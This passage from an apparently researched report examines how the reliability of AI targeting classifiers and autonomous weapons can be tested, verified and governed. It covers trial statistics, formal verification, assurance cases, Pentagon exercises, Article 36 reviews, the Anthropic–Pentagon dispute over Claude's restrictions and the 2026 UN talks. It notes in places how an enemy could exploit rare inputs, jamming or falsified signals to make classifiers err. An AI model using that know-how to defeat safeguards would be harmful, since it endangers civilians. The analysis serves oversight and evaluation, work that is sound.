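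0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108

or about eleven times what they measured. They could test each condition separately. But five kinds of terrain, four seasons, three times of day and four viewing angles make 240 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each would come to 720,000. In practice testers have to assume that results carry over between similar conditions, and in Shaya's radar experiments a 15° change of viewing angle was enough to break that assumption.

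An army preparing for war doesn't know the operational profile (the mix of situations the system will face), because it depends on where the fighting happens and what the enemy does. The enemy may also look for conditions that cause errors and recreate them. A pattern of branches that misleads the classifier might occur by chance on one vehicle in 10,000, but an enemy who discovers it can put it on every truck. Testers also need to know the right answer in each trial, and the army may misjudge the result of a real strike, as the Pentagon did when it first described the Kabul strike as a success.

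### What an update does to old evidence

The 3/n rule applies only to the version that went through the trials. When contractors retrained Maven's algorithms overnight during the war in Ukraine, they changed the weights, so any earlier record was for a different classifier. Engineers can run the new version on the old test images to check whether it has lost any of the old one's abilities, but those images don't cover the new conditions that made the update necessary.

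Reusing a test also weakens it. Suppose engineers produce 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, and keep any that completes 3,000 trials without an error. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A version that passes is no more reliable than the others, despite its perfect record. Testers can prevent this by keeping some images secret from the developers and using them only once, but every update then requires a new set.

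*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices to find which of their assumptions fail for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools. An agent that stores memories from earlier sessions may behave differently a week later, even if nobody has declared a change to it. An ordinary truck classifier with fixed weights doesn't have this problem, though the vehicles in front of its camera may still change.

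### What a proof about a network proves

Formal verification replaces samples with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. The usual property for a classifier is local robustness, the guarantee against small pixel changes that certified defences offer. Let x be an image, y the label the classifier gives it, f_k(x) the score for category k, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The property is then:

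f_y(x′) > f_k(x′) for every k ≠ y and every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i

Programs that check this usually start with the range each pixel can take and calculate the range of each unit, layer by layer, up to the scores. These ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Suppose a quantity u inside the network can lie between −1 and 1, and two units compute h₁ = max(0, u) and h₂ = max(0, −u). The label stays the same if z = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. Each unit can reach 1, so the simple calculation shows only that z is at least −0.5. But the two units can't both be above 0. If the program treats positive and negative values of u as separate cases, one unit is 0 in each case, so z is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds. However, each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits could produce about a billion.

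*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of verification programs. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the problems about it ranged from changes to one pixel to changes across the whole image. The best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The developers of the second-place program built it in two months with an AI coding tool, so verification may improve quickly. Newer designs are still difficult to verify. The contest's two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, had only about 70,000 weights each, roughly a thousandth as many as a standard one.

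Size is not the only limit. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that researchers had trained specifically to be easier to certify, using small photographs of animals and vehicles:

| Largest change to each pixel, as a share of full brightness | Correct labels | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

In the first row, the verifier also ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, after 1,000 seconds on each. Another set of problems in the contest involved a moving camera, which is closer to conditions on a drone, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample for their answer, and the winner did so once.

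Dong and colleagues agree with other researchers that proving no input will cause an error is neither necessary nor realistic, since any practical use involves some acceptable risk. They prefer to estimate what proportion of the inputs near an image the classifier gets wrong, and to account for how often such images occur in use. This is a sensible way to measure errors caused by weather or camera noise, but it is less helpful against an enemy, who may find a very rare input that causes an error and use it repeatedly.

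### Nobody can write the specification "is a civilian"

The robustness property does not require the label y to be correct. If a classifier mistakes a farmer's irrigation pipe for a gun, verification may prove that it will keep making that mistake under small changes in the image's brightness.

To prove that labels are correct, engineers would need a formula for which label each image should get. They can write something like this when a network's inputs have a plain physical meaning. One of the contest's oldest problems concerns small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The networks' five inputs describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, so engineers can state a rule such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, never report that there is no conflict". For a camera, the inputs are thousands of brightness values, and engineers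 train a classifier because they can't write down exactly which combinations of those values show an armed truck.

"Civilian" is harder still, because no formula about pixels could settle whether the man with a rifle among his goats is a lawful target. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and report that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the law of war into software have mostly failed. They also found no practical method for reproducing the judgement of proportionality.

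Verification is more useful for the software around the classifier. Engineers can specify precisely that a weapon must never fire outside certain coordinates, after a certain time or without a certain signal. If the software is simple enough, they may be able to prove that it enforces these limits.

### Operating limits

Operating limits are the stated places, times, target types and conditions in which a system may be used. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) thought that armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations, such as against military vehicles or undersea where there are no civilians, if they restricted the weapons enough in time and space.

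Limits reduce the number of conditions testers have to cover. They also reduce what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a faulty system could do before a person can step in. If a weapon attacks something every ten minutes and nobody can stop it for an hour, a fault could cause six wrongful attacks. Twenty weapons with the same fault could cause 120. A munition with a single warhead can cause only one, and a force that releases munitions one at a time and checks each result before releasing the next can keep the total low.

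A limit works only if something can detect when the weapon has exceeded it. A clock and a satellite receiver can check times and coordinates, although an enemy may jam or falsify the satellite signal. No instrument can check a condition such as "no civilians present", so the army has to rely on its knowledge of the area, which a convoy of refugees can make out of date within minutes. Commanders may also widen the limits when a battle goes badly, and so use the system in conditions nobody has tested.

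### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

A system can also abstain when it is uncertain. In the province with 100 targets among 10,000 vehicles, the strictest threshold in the earlier table flagged 33 targets and one harmless vehicle. A force could let the system act alone on scores above that threshold and have people examine the other 556 vehicles flagged at the original, lower threshold, of which 62 would be targets. This could work well if the reviewers had time and other evidence, but with twenty seconds for each vehicle, they might approve attacks on most of them.

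A weapon that has lost its radio link can't refer a decision to a human, so if it abstains, it has to hold fire. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of a drone that normally identifies targets by combining its own image recognition with input from a human operator and outside intelligence. If the links fail, image recognition alone may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. An enemy could exploit such a rule by jamming the drone. People can also die if a system defending a ship from missiles holds fire.

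Abstaining based on the score fails when the classifier is confidently wrong, as it was about the irrigation pipe. A separate detector can look for inputs unlike those in training. If nearly all the gun barrels in the training images were between 1.8 and 2.2 metres long, the six-metre pipe would be far outside that range, and the detector could stop the attack even though the score was almost 1.

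Real detectors apply the same idea to hundreds of features that a network has learned, measuring how far an image lies from the training images. They can miss a difference that those features don't capture. They can also miss an unfamiliar situation that looks ordinary. The white Corolla in Kabul was an ordinary car, so a detector of unusual images would probably not have stopped the strike. Engineers can make the detector very sensitive, but it then raises more false alarms. An alarm rate of 1% on ordinary vehicles would produce about 100 false alarms in the province, and operators who see hundreds of them may start to ignore the detector or switch it off.

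### Monitoring in use

Monitoring can reveal changes the trials missed. An army can track how many vehicles the system flags each day without knowing which flags are right. If it normally flags 590 of every 10,000 and one day flags 1,200, either there are more targets or something has gone wrong. An error that adds only a few flags, or that replaces correct ones with wrong ones, will not show up in the total.

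To measure errors directly, someone has to find out who or what each strike hit. Suppose an update raises the share of wrongful attacks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If investigators discover only three in ten wrongful attacks, they will find the first one, on average, after about 333 attacks, by which time about three will have occurred. It is safer to run the new version for a while without letting it nominate targets, and to compare its labels with what investigators later establish. This takes time and covers only the places where the army investigates.

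### Joining the evidence into one argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It consists of claims about what must be true, evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Richard and colleagues think that reasoning is the weak point for AI agents. Testers may have a clear requirement and good test results but no sound reason to expect the same results in the field.

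A case can divide a risk into parts that testers can measure. Imagine a weapon that patrols a closed area of sea and attacks enemy warships. For it to attack a merchant ship, three things have to happen:

risk per patrol = chance that a merchant ship enters × chance that the classifier mistakes it for a warship × chance that a second check misses the mistake

If these chances are at most 2%, 1% and 10%, the risk is at most 1 in 50,000 patrols. Showing this directly would take about 150,000 clean patrols. Testing the parts separately would take about 150 patrols without an intruding merchant ship, 300 merchant ships that the classifier labels correctly, and 30 misidentified ships that the second check catches.

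The reduction in testing is smaller than it looks. Each of the three limits has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so testers can be only about 85% confident that all three hold. They also have to test the second check on ships the classifier has already misidentified, and may need thousands of images to find 30 of them. A second check that uses the same camera might miss nearly all of these errors. Still, the case shows exactly which assumptions to examine.

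The table sketches a fuller case for the sea and tries to build the same one for a weapon that attacks fighters in a city:

| Claim | Warships in a closed sea area | Fighters among people in a city |
|---|---|---|
| The target has a definition that testers can apply | A list of enemy ship classes | Breaks: status depends on conduct and purpose |
| Few others are present | Patrols and radar can confirm this | Breaks: civilians are always present |
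| Tests resemble use | Partly: few ship types, but varied weather and angles | Breaks: too many situations, and fighters can dress as civilians |
| Testers know the right answers | Other records identify each ship | Breaks: labels often come from the army's own suspicions |
| The system stops when uncertain | It holds fire and reports | It can hold fire, but may not know when to |
| Errors come to light | Owners report a missing ship | Doubtful: the army may record victims as fighters |

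The sea case still needs strong evidence. The list of ship classes doesn't distinguish a warship that has surrendered from one that is still fighting, so the system would have to recognise surrender or a person would have to be able to recall the weapon. The enemy might disguise a warship as a freighter, or a captain might ignore the closure. The classifier also has to be accurate enough, and accuracy was still a problem for the Pentagon's software for recognising Chinese vessels. The case might fail, but testers would know which part had failed and could work on it.

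The city case fails at the first claim, and more trials can't fix that. A trial counts as a success only if someone can establish whether the person was a lawful target, and agreement with an intelligence list doesn't establish that. Also, if 5,000 civilians walk past the weapon every day, even a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 means it would wrongly select someone every two days on average.

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in military command. They find that the documented methods can't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission, may be possible as methods mature. They also recommend that evidence have an expiry condition and a named owner. For the sea patrol, the evidence might expire when a new class of ship appears or when engineers change the sensor. In a city, a narrower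 claim could be that the software notices people who walk towards a target that officers have already chosen. Testers can check that claim because they can see whether a person was there.

### What military evaluators still lack

CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that the number of studies using benchmarks, or shared sets of problems, to compare language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. Armed forces may have secret tests that this count would miss. CSIS says the Pentagon has published guidelines for testing AI but lacks an active collection of benchmarks based on military work. CSIS recommends uplift studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI, and realistic exercises where information is poor and an adversary tries to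 deceive participants.

The US Air Force has begun running such comparisons in a series of exercises called DASH. In July 2025, teams matched weapons to targets that had already been identified. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's options would have worked. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

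The Pentagon's official account of the exercise was more positive. It described the software as about as accurate as people and said that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. It also said that two companies had each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. Even if the problems were independent and the software had solved all 20 correctly, testers could have concluded only that it fails on fewer than about 14% of such problems.

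The next exercise asked for broader plans. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems took less than a minute, and that evaluators considered the best tool's options viable and tactically valid 97% of the time. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. The officer in charge said his team had seen no hallucinations (invented information). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with subtle errors by planning software in other Air Force tests. This is good evidence that AI can help staff plan faster. However, the 97% is for the best tool, and picking the best tool after the test tends to exaggerate how well it will do next time. A tactically valid plan can also target a school that a database wrongly lists as a naval facility.

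Uplift studies can detect large improvements with relatively few cases. If AI cuts wrong approvals from 10% to 5%, a study with about 430 cases in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cuts them from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the study needs about 47,000 cases in each group for the same chance. Exercises like DASH can therefore show that a tool is useful with far fewer cases than they need to show that it rarely causes a wrongful attack.

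Existing rules may be less of a problem than the capacity to apply them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's software-testing requirements and AI guidance explicitly support finding out which conditions a system works in. But *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a programme might declare an AI component ready because it works with the rest of the equipment, while overlooking risks in the algorithm.

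The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing has also shrunk. Office of Senator Warren (2026) reports that its authorised civilian posts were cut from 126 to 30, while the number of weapon programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173. Programmes per post therefore rose from about two to nearly six, although many of these weapons contain no AI and not all the posts were filled. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that electronic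 warfare was one of the fields where expertise was missing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of the programmes that use a faster route into service, but that its list included just 15 of them in February 2026.

In October 2026 the same auditors published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage continuous monitoring after deployment, but three officials did not know whether anyone would do this for their systems, though some of the projects were still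 at an early stage. The group that helps teach the department about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had three in February.

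## What do law and military policy require today?

International law sets no maximum error rate for a weapon. Most states must review new weapons before using them, and the United States has further rules, but the state that wants the weapon usually decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. A weapon is prohibited in all circumstances if, for example, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons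 since the 1970s.

Reviewers need test results from conditions like those of a weapon's intended use to judge whether it can reliably distinguish armed trucks from tractors. But Article 36 doesn't specify any tests. States need not publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. The article also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Reviewers do have to consider human judgement, though, because they must ask whether commanders could follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions while using the weapon.

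Retraining can change which trucks a weapon attacks without changing anything an inspector could see, whereas a rifle is much the same ten years after passing its legal review. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2006 calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon, but it is hard to say how large a software change must be to require one. Suppose contractors retrain a classifier every week, and a proper review takes eight weeks. The army must then either use software at least eight weeks old, while the enemy changes its camouflage, or use versions that no lawyer has reviewed.

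A state could instead review the updating procedure once, deciding in advance what may change and which tests each version must pass. This is more practical, but it relies heavily on the tests. If each of 52 weekly updates had a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. A weapon that adjusted its own weights during a battle would be even harder to review, because nobody would have tested the version that made the attack.

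Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only proposes targets is a "means or method of warfare". A state that thinks it isn't could adopt a program like Lavender without an Article 36 review.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires evidence of reliability. It also requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". This doesn't always mean approving each target. A commander might satisfy the judgement requirement by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch.

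The directive requires realistic tests of hardware and software, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists further requirements, including adequate training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. The directive is therefore more explicit about updates than Article 36, but officials must still decide whether 300 trials without a failure are enough or whether they need 3,000.

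Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second review takes place before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision that the Deputy Secretary can waive most of this "in cases of urgent military need". It also cited an earlier statement that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous.

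Congress has since required the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The military could still use the weapon for weeks before Congress hears about it.

The directive covers weapons, so it does not require senior review of software like Maven that recommends targets to an officer. An officer's approval keeps a person in the process, but it is not evidence that the recommendations are accurate.

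The 2023 text remained in place through 2025. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update that could change any of these requirements. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it was due by early September. Congress was also working on rules, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of them in July.

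### The civilian-harm programme and the case for speed

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm in American operations. It called for specialists in military commands, better records of civilian casualties, and teams that would challenge proposed targets to counter misidentification and confirmation bias. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect and teach the lessons. The plan was meant to improve both evidence about errors and human judgement, and it covered strikes with or without AI.

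In March 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the centre and the office that oversaw the programme, although Congress had written the centre into law. Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, argued that the military should focus on lethality and that rules of engagement restricted soldiers too much. Closing the programme removed people whose job was to find out when a strike had hit the wrong target, but it did not change the law of war.

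In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth argues for faster adoption on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. In June, Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In the autumn, Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reported on December 2 that its planners had set deadlines for the next steps (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

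The argument for fielding software quickly has some merit. Delay can lead to the deaths of soldiers whom better software would have protected, and of civilians, if the software would have found a school that a database had missed. But comparing that harm with the harm from errors requires an estimate of how often the software is wrong, and the Pentagon has been cutting back the offices that could have supplied one.

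### Anthropic's two restrictions

A supplier can also limit what an army does with its software. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans for military users. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

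Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. Apart from reliability, the company said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

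On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He called its concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. In early March, Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws.

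Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, that the company's terms restricted the military more than the law did, and that it wanted a role in approving operations. On the last point, he later said that Anthropic had expected officers to call it in real time if they needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

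The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two restrictions. Neither side disputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, or see what officers typed into it. The restrictions were therefore promises in a contract that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon would have had a strong objection if officers had needed to phone the company for permission during a battle.

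### Two courts, two answers

The laws behind the two labels define a supply chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
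| Ruling | The label was unlawful | The label was lawful, by two votes to one |

The district court held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The judge noted that a day after the formal decision to apply the label, Michael was still negotiating a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

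The appeals court held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, but said the Pentagon would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training. It wrote that the military could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits that the government disliked.

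On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the label under the 2018 law stands.

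### Who judges whether a model is reliable?

The courts had to decide what powers the government had and whether it had used them lawfully, so neither ruling settled whether Claude is reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that it would stop working when soldiers needed it. A model that never refuses an order could satisfy the Pentagon's concern and still be dangerously inaccurate.

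Each side has knowledge that the other lacks. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model has failed in the company's own tests, but it can't see how the military uses Claude. The Pentagon knows its own operations. According to the district court, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it for use. Both sides also have interests at stake, since Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect and the Pentagon wants to adopt AI quickly.

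In practice the Pentagon has the final say, because it can buy from someone else. Even the district court that ruled against the Pentagon agreed that it is free to choose its supplier. Hegseth said other suppliers had not raised the same concerns. That shows they were willing to accept the terms, but it is not evidence that their models make fewer mistakes.

The "all lawful uses" clause leaves any requirements for evidence of reliability and for human judgement to the law and Pentagon policy, so the department's own reviewers decide whether a weapon is reliable enough to be lawful. Anthropic's restriction instead kept people in control of lethal decisions until the company thought its models were good enough, whatever the Pentagon's tests had found. An independent body with access to both the model and the military's test results could make that judgement, but neither Article 36 nor Directive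 3000.09 requires one.

Both sides could cite the unpredictability of such models. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, was enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The judges treated unpredictability as a reason to let the military avoid a supplier, but it is also a reason to keep such a model out of an autonomous weapon, whoever supplies it.

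### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, has argued since 2021 that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Meeting that standard requires evidence, and a weapon with a good average record could still fail it if nobody could predict when it would err. An example is a classifier that works on nineteen mornings and fails on the twentieth.

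The Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and no evidence would lift this ban. Its legal reason is that civilians and wounded soldiers are hard for a machine to recognise, and its ethical reason is that it is wrong to leave decisions about life and death to sensors and software. The ethical reason resembles the philosophical objections that would still apply if the weapons became more accurate. The ban would not cover every weapon that kills people, because a missile aimed at a tank targets an object even though it may kill the crew.

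For all other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross proposes limits on targets, places, duration and scale, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. These rules would require both reliability and human judgement. One suggested limit would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature. A tank qualifies, but an ordinary truck carrying shells is a target only because of its use. A weapon sent to find such trucks would break that limit even if its classifier recognised every truck correctly.

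### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

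Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. More than 100 states wanted a new law. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on November 21 with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, adds that members must work by consensus and that the result may carry no legal obligations. For now, the agreement does not require evidence of reliability or human judgement.

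Accounts of who blocked the stronger mandate differ in emphasis. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) blames both Russia and the United States. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of a binding treaty. Russia has long maintained that the existing law of war is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the declaration on military AI it launched in 2023.

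China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined these as lethal, entirely free of human control, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few weapons that an army would want to buy meet all five criteria. For example, a drone that searches a valley for armed trucks would fall outside the definition if it responded to a recall signal, even if it often attacked farmers.

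Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it fell short of Guterres's hopes. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Groups of states went outside the convention to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons made the same way would bind only the states that joined it.
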